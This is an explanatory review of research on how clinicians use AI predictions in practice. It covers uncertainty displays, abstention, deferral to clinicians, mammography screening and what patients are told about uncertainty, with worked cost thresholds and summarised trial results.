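In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality instead of a label, so a figure near 50% indicated uncertainty. The radiologists gave their own probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged assessments of five experienced chest specialists.

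The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

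Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when its predicted probability was in the middle range, so the average did not change. This counts against the third premise, because a radiologist who saw an uncertain prediction could have ignored it and done as well as without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how people combine evidence:

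ln(final odds) = *d* × ln(own odds) + *b* × ln(likelihood ratio).

"Own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without AI. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the abnormality than for those without it. An ideal radiologist would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. The real radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

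Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a faint shadow on one X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to a probability of 40%. Because both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI adds no information and the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent opinion divides its odds (0.4/0.6) by the odds for an average patient (0.1/0.9), which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds by this ratio gives 0.67 × 6 = 4, a probability of 80%, so an uncertain prediction has made the radiologist more confident. Even at half weight (*b* = 0.5), the probability rises to 62%.

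The experiment compared AI with no AI, so it does not show the effect of adding uncertainty to a bare label. A plain "abnormal" for the same X-ray might have done more harm than "40%". The result shows that experts can misuse an honestly reported probability, even after an introduction that covered the AI's accuracy and 50 example cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, discussed with other ways of withholding predictions, is motivated by a similar concern.

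Every experiment described here kept the prediction visible, unlike the hidden predictions that *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) studies.

### Percentages beside a language model's advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 Chinese medical students on 15 prescribing questions with five possible drugs each. GPT-4o gave the advice and was right on 73% of the questions in the test bank. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Half of each group also saw an explanation. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after the advice, and the table shows the average share they finally gave to the correct drug.

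| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single recommendation with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Percentages with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, percentages helped when the advice was wrong and hurt a little when it was right, so the overall results were almost the same. Percentages also brought the students' trust closer to the AI's actual accuracy of 73%. Students who saw a single recommendation changed their answers as if the AI were right 80% to 90% of the time, compared with 72% to 78% for those who saw percentages.

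Khanna and colleagues conclude, more negatively, that percentages amplify the harm of explanations. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation made students do 3.1 points worse with a single recommendation and 6.6 points worse with percentages. But the difference between those two effects has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence for amplification is weak. Students who saw percentages and an explanation also did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation. The table better supports a simpler conclusion, that a persuasive explanation can undo much of the caution that percentages create.

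The percentages may not account for all of the improvement, because that display also named a second drug, which was sometimes the correct one. A fairer test would show all the students the same two drugs and give the percentages to only half of them.

Qualified doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Those offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

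In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to warn physicians about errors in AI recommendations. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

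This is the most encouraging result for the third and fourth premises, because the participants were physicians and the outcome was the quality of their reasoning. However, the trial's abstract reports only one overall difference, so it is unclear from the abstract whether physicians did worse when the advice was right. Physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the improvement. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other language models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would make themselves. The traffic light might therefore work less well on errors the AI makes on its own.

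In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 members of the public to make predictions from personal records, such as whether a student would pass a class. People who saw the AI's uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only its prediction. But this benefit depends on how good the uncertainty measure is. The researchers had used the correct answers to check that it separated the AI's errors from its correct predictions, so in effect they guaranteed the second premise and then found support for the third. A hospital cannot run that check on a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown.

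Results from lay people or students may not apply to physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that fluent explanations of wrong AI advice reduced lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* (NCT07457840), would test how clinicians respond to uncertainty intervals. About 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants will assess eight cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will see AI probabilities with and without 95% intervals, and half the predictions will be deliberately misleading. The registry lists the trial as not yet accepting participants.

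### Lists of possible diagnoses

There is less evidence on prediction sets, partly because it is unclear how a doctor should use one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a set is underdefined. Suppose a set with 95% coverage contains mole and melanoma. The coverage guarantee does not determine what to do next, so one doctor might send the patient home because a mole seems more likely, while another might order a biopsy because melanoma is in the set.

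Showing doctors a list of possible diagnoses does not necessarily make them more careful. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists were more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions when it presented such a list, and that they performed best when it set out its reasoning step by step. Prediction sets might do better because they have a coverage guarantee, which a language model's list lacks, but researchers need to test this.

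### Whether extra care catches the error

A warning can prevent an error by stopping clinicians from abandoning their own correct judgement or by prompting them to look for something they have missed. The first is easier, because they already have the right answer.

In Khanna and colleagues' study, some students first chose the correct drug and then saw the AI recommend a wrong one. The average share they gave to the correct drug fell to 35.7%, or 21.3% if they saw an explanation. A warning that persuaded them to keep their first answer would have prevented most of that loss. When both the student and the AI were wrong, students gave the correct drug a share of less than 5%. Doubting the AI would not have helped them unless they also looked something up.

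Wrong AI suggestions can lead even experienced radiologists to abandon correct judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The display gave no indication of uncertainty. These radiologists evidently had the skill to rate most mammograms correctly, so a well-placed warning might have helped.

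Expertise also affects how well clinicians can act on doubt. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. The odds of following a wrong estimate were about 90% lower for advanced residents than for beginners. Advanced residents' median confidence in wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for beginners. Warnings might therefore matter most to beginners, who are also the least able to work out the right answer once warned.

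Some warnings will come when the clinician is already unsure. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet), found that examiners were less confident in cases where wrong AI guidance changed their minds. The AI's assessments were also often unstable in those cases. Showing that instability might have discouraged examiners from deferring to the AI, but it would not have made the tissue easier to judge. The study did not test such a display.

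### Preferences and performance

Clinicians often like uncertainty displays, but this does not show that the displays improve decisions. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 nurses about a model that uses sensors in older people's homes to detect infections. The nurses consistently rated its calibrated intervals as clear, trustworthy and useful, and responded negatively to simpler intervals three times as wide. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the tool if the range were even narrower. The survey did not test whether the intervals improved decisions.

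The nurses' approval is especially weak evidence because the intervals in Ugwu and colleagues' formula depend only on whether the predicted probability is above or below 0.5. Every patient on the same side of 0.5 would get the same interval, so its width could not help a nurse decide which predictions to doubt.

*Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) describes discussions with five clinicians from a children's hospital about a model that predicts cardiac arrest within ten minutes. At first they all preferred a sketch that showed the predicted risk with its error. But when they talked about treatment, that sketch mainly led them to discuss the risk alone. A less intuitive sketch, which made periods of low uncertainty stand out, led all five to discuss how the risk and its uncertainty were related.

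These clinicians cared more about the source of the uncertainty than its size. For example, they wanted to know whether a sensor had fallen off the patient. They also said that a rising risk would always make them reassess the patient, however uncertain the prediction was, so an interval would not change that decision. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this view is, but they suggest that a message such as "heart rate missing for ten minutes" may be more useful in intensive care than a wider interval.

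Greater trust can even be a warning sign. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans. When they were shown uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. This is an improvement if they spent the saved time on doubtful outlines and a danger if they overlooked more errors, but trust and speed alone don't show which happened. The pharmacists' trust also rose when they saw the histogram, although their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the plain display.

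Toh, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives*, also found that explanations and uncertainty made AI seem more usable to 131 medical students, but the students still needed the uncertainty put into a clinical context.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The main threat to the validity of these experiments is that their AI systems were wrong far more often than a good medical AI would be. Lester's pill classifier was wrong 21% of the time, GPT-4o 27%, and the simulated mammogram system 30% after ten correct suggestions. Half of the recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial contained errors. Researchers use high error rates because they need enough errors to study. Lester's classifier was normally 98.46% accurate, but the researchers lowered its accuracy to 79% so that each pharmacist would not have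 to check thousands of vials.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row does not expect the AI to make a mistake, the way they would if it had just made several. Vigilance also fades during long, repetitive work, as Lester notes, and pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time checking medicines, but the median visit in the trial lasted only about an hour.

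Even a perfectly rational clinician would miss more errors when they are rare. Suppose a clinician's suspicion of an AI output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right outputs and 2 for wrong ones. The clinician overrules the AI when suspicion exceeds a cut-off. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as overruling a right output, and the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the cut-off that minimises total harm is

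1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / (20*p*)].

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best cut-off | Errors missed | Right outputs overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (pharmacist trial) | 0.16 | 3% | 43% |
| 1.5% (the same AI's normal rate) | 1.59 | 34% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.96 | 83% | 0.2% |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row. When errors are very rare, overruling the AI on moderate suspicion would do more harm than good, because nearly all the outputs that look suspicious are right. An experiment with a 21% error rate could therefore find that clinicians catch almost every error, even if the same clinicians would miss most errors in practice, where errors are much rarer.

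The rarity of serious errors is also a reason to give clinicians a good uncertainty display. In the earlier example, a measure flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases, including 8 of the 10 serious errors. The error rate is therefore 0.8% among flagged cases, compared with 0.1% overall, so a rational clinician can use a lower cut-off for flagged cases. If the flags are unrelated to the clinician's own suspicion, the share of errors missed falls from 83% to about 56%. This best case assumes that clinicians know these error rates and weigh the evidence correctly, which the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not do.

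Whether a display helps overall also depends on how rare errors are. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, showing students percentages without explanations raised the probability they gave to the right drug by 7.8 points when the AI's advice was wrong, and lowered it by 3.3 points when the advice was right. Given these effects, percentages improve the average only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the average would fall by about 3 points. A drop that small may not change the prescription, but it can. Wu and colleagues' trial of management plans suggested that unnecessary doubt has drawbacks for doctors too.

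An experiment with realistic error rates would have to be very large. To detect an increase from 50% to 65% in the share of serious errors that clinicians catch, researchers would need about 170 errors in each group. At one error per 1,000 cases, that is about 170,000 cases per group. A hospital could instead insert occasional known errors into routine work, with a second person correcting any that clinicians missed. These errors would still be more frequent than natural ones, but clinicians would see them during an ordinary shift, among long runs of correct outputs.

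## Withholding the prediction when the model is unsure

With selective prediction, the system shows an output only when its uncertainty measure rates the output as reliable, and otherwise leaves the case to the clinician. An uncertainty display, by contrast, shows doubtful predictions and leaves the clinician to judge how much weight to give them. Withholding a wrong prediction prevents it from misleading the clinician, which matters because wrong AI suggestions have led even very experienced radiologists to abandon correct readings of mammograms.

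Withholding does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, and clinicians may trust those errors more if they know the system withholds doubtful predictions. A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain at each level of withholding, but not which level to choose.

### How much doubt justifies a referral

Chow's rule answers that question by comparing costs. It takes its name from C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong prediction costs *E*, referring the case to a clinician costs *R*, and a right prediction costs nothing. If the prediction has a probability *w* of being wrong, using it costs *wE* on average, so a referral is cheaper when

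*w* > *R*/*E*.

If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should withhold any prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a medical system needs separate thresholds for calling a patient healthy and calling a patient ill. Let *p* be the patient's probability of disease, and let *M*, *F* and *R* be the losses from a missed disease, a false alarm and a referral. The expected loss is *pM* if the system calls the patient healthy and (1 − *p*)*F* if it calls the patient ill. The system should therefore call the patient healthy if *p* is below *R*/*M*, call the patient ill if *p* is above 1 − *R*/*F*, and refer the patient if *p* is in between. The table uses *R* = 1 and *F* = 10.

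| Cost of a missed disease | Clear the patient | Refer to a clinician | Call the patient ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below 5% | 5% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 1,000 | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 90% | Above 90% |
| 10,000 | Below 0.01% | 0.01% to 90% | Above 90% |

When a miss is very harmful, only the lower threshold changes, and it drops sharply. In breast screening, about six women in 1,000 have cancer. Under the last row, the AI could clear a woman only if her risk was 60 times lower than that, or about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to find no cancers among about 30,000 cleared women to be reasonably sure that the system met this standard.

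These calculations treat the cost of a referral as fixed, but clinicians make mistakes too. If the clinician's time costs *T* and the clinician would be wrong with probability *q*, a referral costs *T* + *qE*, and the system should withhold the prediction when

*w* > *q* + *T*/*E*.

With *T* = 1, *E* = 1,000 and *q* = 2%, the threshold is 2.1%. If clinicians never made mistakes, it would be 0.1%. However serious the error, the threshold never falls below *q*, because referring a patient to a clinician who is more likely to be wrong than the model does no good. Developers therefore need to know how often clinicians are wrong on the cases the system refers to them.

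### Hiding, routing and deferring

A system can withhold unreliable predictions by hiding them, so that the clinician still assesses every patient but sees only the predictions rated reliable. It can also route whole cases, so that the AI alone handles cases with high-confidence predictions and clinicians take the rest. A high-confidence error is more dangerous under routing because no clinician sees the case.

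Learning to defer is a form of routing that also accounts for how accurate the clinicians are. Developers use past decisions by the AI and by clinicians to estimate which is more likely to be right about each kind of case. Such a system may keep a case it is unsure about if clinicians do even worse on similar ones.

Some evidence supports dividing the work between clinicians and AI instead of showing clinicians every prediction. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of experiments in many fields, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Agarwal and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their experiment with radiologists.

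### Breast screening with AI alone on the confident cases

Many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that most mammograms show no cancer and that programmes are short of radiologists. Routing could save much of the reading work.

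In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), published in the journal *Radiology*, Sarah Verboom and colleagues simulated such a system with 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht in the Netherlands. They used half to set the thresholds and half to test them. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, the AI gives each examination a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. This measure is the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region, and it is highest when that score is midway between a clear no and a clear yes. If the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

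| | Two radiologists read everything | AI reads alone when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |

The AI read examinations better when the uncertainty measure classed it as certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. On the examinations it was certain about, the AI found 85.4% of cancers and pairs of radiologists found 88.9%. The reported rates imply that this group contained only about 77 cancers, so the radiologists found cancer in about three more women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

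The AI would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found at screening. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her a low probability of cancer, and this prediction counted as certain. The case was also hard, since the first of the two radiologists had scored the breast as normal.

In this simulation, the AI made 19% of the recall decisions with no radiologist involved. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so the AI would read fewer of their examinations alone. In an interview with the medical news outlet AJMC (2025), Verboom said the figures would probably differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination.

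Verboom and colleagues also suggest a more cautious version, which AJMC quotes. The AI would decide alone only when it predicted a low probability of cancer with high certainty, and radiologists would read everything else. This would keep the lower threshold of Chow's rule and drop the upper one. No woman would be recalled without a radiologist's approval, but this version would not have prevented the one confident miss.

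The idea is older than the Dutch study. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested it on German examinations, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that supplied no training data. When the AI read every examination alone, it was worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2%. When it decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The AI correctly cleared 63% of examinations. An AI that is worse than radiologists on average can therefore still improve screening if it reads only the cases it is good at.

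The German study included only cancers that double reading had found, so its results do not show how often the AI would confidently clear a woman whose cancer the radiologists had also missed. Vara, which employed several members of the team, funded the study.

A programme can also route examinations by the AI's suspicion score, without a separate uncertainty measure. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied this to 122,969 Norwegian examinations with scores from 1 to 10. Radiologists had found cancer in 0.61% of them. Leaving scores of 1 to 5 unread would have halved the reading work and lowered the detection rate to 0.60%. Having radiologists read only examinations with a score of 10 would have lowered the rate to 0.53%, or about 13% fewer cancers. Chow's rule predicts this pattern, because each further cut in human reading leaves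 unread the examinations of women at higher risk than the last.

### Learning who is more likely to be right

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns when to defer from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, explain that it does not need to change the diagnostic AI, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product. For each confidence score, CoDoC estimates the advantage of deferring:

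advantage = *λ* × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − *λ*) × (change in specificity).

The developers choose *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, to express how much finding disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. CoDoC defers when the advantage is positive.

Suppose the past records cover 200 women with cancer and 20,000 without. In one range of scores, the AI classifies all 1,020 women as normal, but 20 of them had cancer. Radiologists recalled 8 of the 20 with cancer and 30 of the 1,000 without. Deferring to the radiologists in this range would raise sensitivity by 8/200, or 4 percentage points, and lower specificity by 30/20,000, or 0.15 points. With *λ* at 0.5, the system should defer.

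Cancers are so rare that many thresholds can fit past records equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before choosing when to defer. Compared with standard double reading on British mammograms from 25,856 women, one version raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% without losing sensitivity. Another raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%.

In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, the deferral method CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral strategy based on the other two systems' confidence scores could have brought a significant improvement.

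*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an uncertainty measure to learning to defer. When diagnosing fluid around the lung, this method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learning to defer alone, at the same F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms). *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Using a decision model to choose between them reduced the number of patients who needed a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

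### Hiding predictions in the emergency department

Most of these results come from combining an AI's outputs with decisions that clinicians made earlier, without AI. This assumes that clinicians who learn that the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without it. Leibig and colleagues acknowledge that their design let them avoid modelling how people and AI interact.

This assumption is harder to justify when a clinician sees some predictions but not others. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One AI model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate auditor model hid predictions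 that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

The clinicians' original decisions were real, but the researchers simulated their responses to the AI. Simulated clinicians always accepted a visible warning if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. They accepted 20% of visible warnings about other patients, and never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table shows the AUC for predicting what happened to the patients, with a range for the three types of auditor.

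| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped at discharge, where clinicians were better than the AI, because it prevented most of the harm from bad advice. At triage, where the AI was better, hiding predictions removed at least half of the benefit. A hospital loses more by hiding predictions when its AI is better. When Brown and colleagues replaced the Vanderbilt triage model with an artificial one that was right 95% of the time, the AUC was 0.941 with all predictions visible and at most 0.842 with some hidden.

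The simulation cannot show whether hiding a prediction changes what clinicians do, because simulated clinicians who see no prediction keep their original decision, and none ever becomes less worried about a patient. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how users would interpret a missing alert. They also warn that clinicians could learn to trust every visible alert, which would worsen automation bias if the auditor became outdated.

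### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 American clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none of them. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

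The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients. At least four physicians had reviewed the diagnoses in each case. An AI model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each of the three conditions, which gave 135 predictions. Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced 28 selected predictions, though no clinician encountered all 28.

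The researchers selected those 28 by checking them against the true diagnoses, and only about one in ten was right. No hospital could select predictions this well. The trial therefore tests how clinicians respond to an abstention when the system abstains on almost exactly the right cases. The table gives the results for the conditions with selected predictions.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
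|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

If the assumption were true, the last column would match the first. It does for unneeded treatments, but missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant relative increase of 35%. The clinicians missed treatments about as often when the AI abstained as when it gave wrong advice. Abstaining therefore seems to have prevented none of the harm from wrong "unlikely" predictions, although it prevented nearly all the harm from wrong "likely" ones.

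The results for diagnosis are less worrying. Accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% when the AI abstained. (*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, an earlier version of the paper, gave 66%, 56% and 64%.) Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome in advance, so the finding about missed treatments needs confirmation.

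The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with them. But a general reluctance to treat later cases is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have reduced unneeded treatments and increased missed treatments for conditions whose predictions stayed visible. Missed treatments for those conditions instead fell from 15% to 11%.

### Why an abstention might lead to missed treatment

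Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take an abstention to mean that the patient does not have the condition. Before seeing any abstentions, clinicians had to select the correct statement, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept it in mind while assessing patients.

Another proposed explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the AI shows a high score for pneumonia but withholds its prediction for heart failure. The clinician may give antibiotics and think less about the heart. An experiment could test this by hiding all three predictions for some patients, so that no other diagnosis stands out. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw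 either all of the AI's input or none. In that study, withholding the input reduced the harm from wrong AI input. This fits availability bias, but the task and the participants were very different.

The abstention message may also signal that a case is hard. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated the difficulty of these cases at 1.27 on average when the AI abstained, compared with 1.17 without AI. An uncertain clinician might delay treatment until there is more evidence, but such a small difference in ratings is weak support for this.

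Experience with clinical decision support tools may help. When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The researchers suggest formal training on what an abstention means, which a further trial could test.

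### Why the kind of error matters

Overall accuracy gives a missed treatment the same weight as an unneeded one, but people who fear missed disease consider the missed treatment worse. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

Without AI, clinicians miss 31 of every 100 treatments that patients need and choose 40 of every 100 that they do not. If a missed treatment is five times as bad as an unneeded one, the total harm is 31 × 5 + 40 = 195. It rises to 260 when clinicians see wrong predictions and to 251 when the system hides them, so hiding them undoes about 14% of the added harm. If both errors counted equally, it would undo about half.

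For the predictions that were not hidden, clinicians' correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the group with abstentions. Selective prediction did best in a rough average over all 135 predictions, with 77% correct, compared with 75% when every prediction was shown and 73% without AI.

Missed treatments could still increase overall. They rose by 11 points where the AI abstained and fell by 4 points, which was not statistically significant, where it did not. At those rates, the total increases if the AI abstains in more than about 27% of the cases where a patient needs treatment. A system that rarely abstains would probably stay below that share, but a cautious one might exceed it. The Dutch screening system, for example, was uncertain about 62% of examinations.

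This creates a problem for Chow's rule, under which the system withholds more predictions when missing a disease would do more harm. The rule assumes that clinicians will assess the withheld cases as well as they do without AI. If they miss more disease after an abstention, a threshold meant to prevent missed disease could lead to more of it. Developers should therefore measure *q*, the clinician's error rate, after clinicians have seen the abstention message, separately for missed disease and false alarms.

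## What patients are told and what the rules require

Doctors who see how uncertain a prediction is must also decide whether to tell the patient. Most patients cannot check a scan or spot a wrong dose, but they can choose a different treatment, ask for another test or get a second opinion.

### The case for telling patients

Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, including one for people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue. This group wanted doctors to include uncertainty intervals when explaining a choice of treatment. One member recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival, and now wondered how reliable that figure was. The member thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would have helped the family weigh the benefits against the side effects.

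The same member called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware that any predictive model is uncertain, but accepted that some patients would not want the details. The details might also make no difference if only one treatment was available. This supports offering the information and letting patients decline it.

Riley and colleagues summarise the member's view as a duty to give the information to patients who request it. But a patient who thinks the 70% is exact has no reason to ask. A doctor could solve this by saying the figure is an estimate and offering to explain how precise it is.

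Riley and colleagues suggest that disclosure could have other benefits. A precise, well-calibrated prediction could reduce a patient's anxiety and make the patient more likely to keep to the treatment, while a very uncertain one could justify leaving the model out of the decision. The consultations do not test this, because they record what people want and not how they react when a doctor tells them how uncertain a prediction is. People who take part in consultations may also be more interested in evidence than most patients.

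Some patients do not want to know whether their doctor used AI. In Koshmanova and colleagues' interviews with Belgian men with prostate cancer, one patient compared AI to a plumber's tools, which he would not ask about, but another wanted to know when AI had influenced his physician's opinion. In the survey for the same study, 12 of 51 patients were unsure whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis, so they were in a poor position to ask how uncertain its output was.

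### Reasons for caution

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards guide the design of materials that help patients choose between treatments. They advise caution about presenting uncertainty around a risk because it may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand", as quoted by Riley and colleagues. A review by Politi and colleagues, also cited by Riley's team, concludes that patients' reactions may depend on their personality and values and on how the doctor presents the uncertainty.

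Patients can also confuse a risk with the uncertainty about that risk, which is one reason statisticians disagree about intervals. Riley and colleagues give the example of a woman with an 80% predicted risk that her breast cancer will return within five years. They suggest her doctor could say that of 100 people with the same estimated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence. This is easy to understand but not quite right, because the interval describes the underlying risk, and the number of recurrences also varies by chance. If the underlying risk is 78%, the number in one group of 100 could easily be from 70 to 86.

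Several physicians in the Belgian study feared that disclosure could harm patients. Developers often design AI to miss as few cancers as possible, which produces more false alarms. Patients who saw these false alarms might become anxious, lose trust in a physician who disagreed with the AI, or have procedures they did not need. A radiation oncologist added that patients can already feel "completely lost" when choosing between two equally good options.

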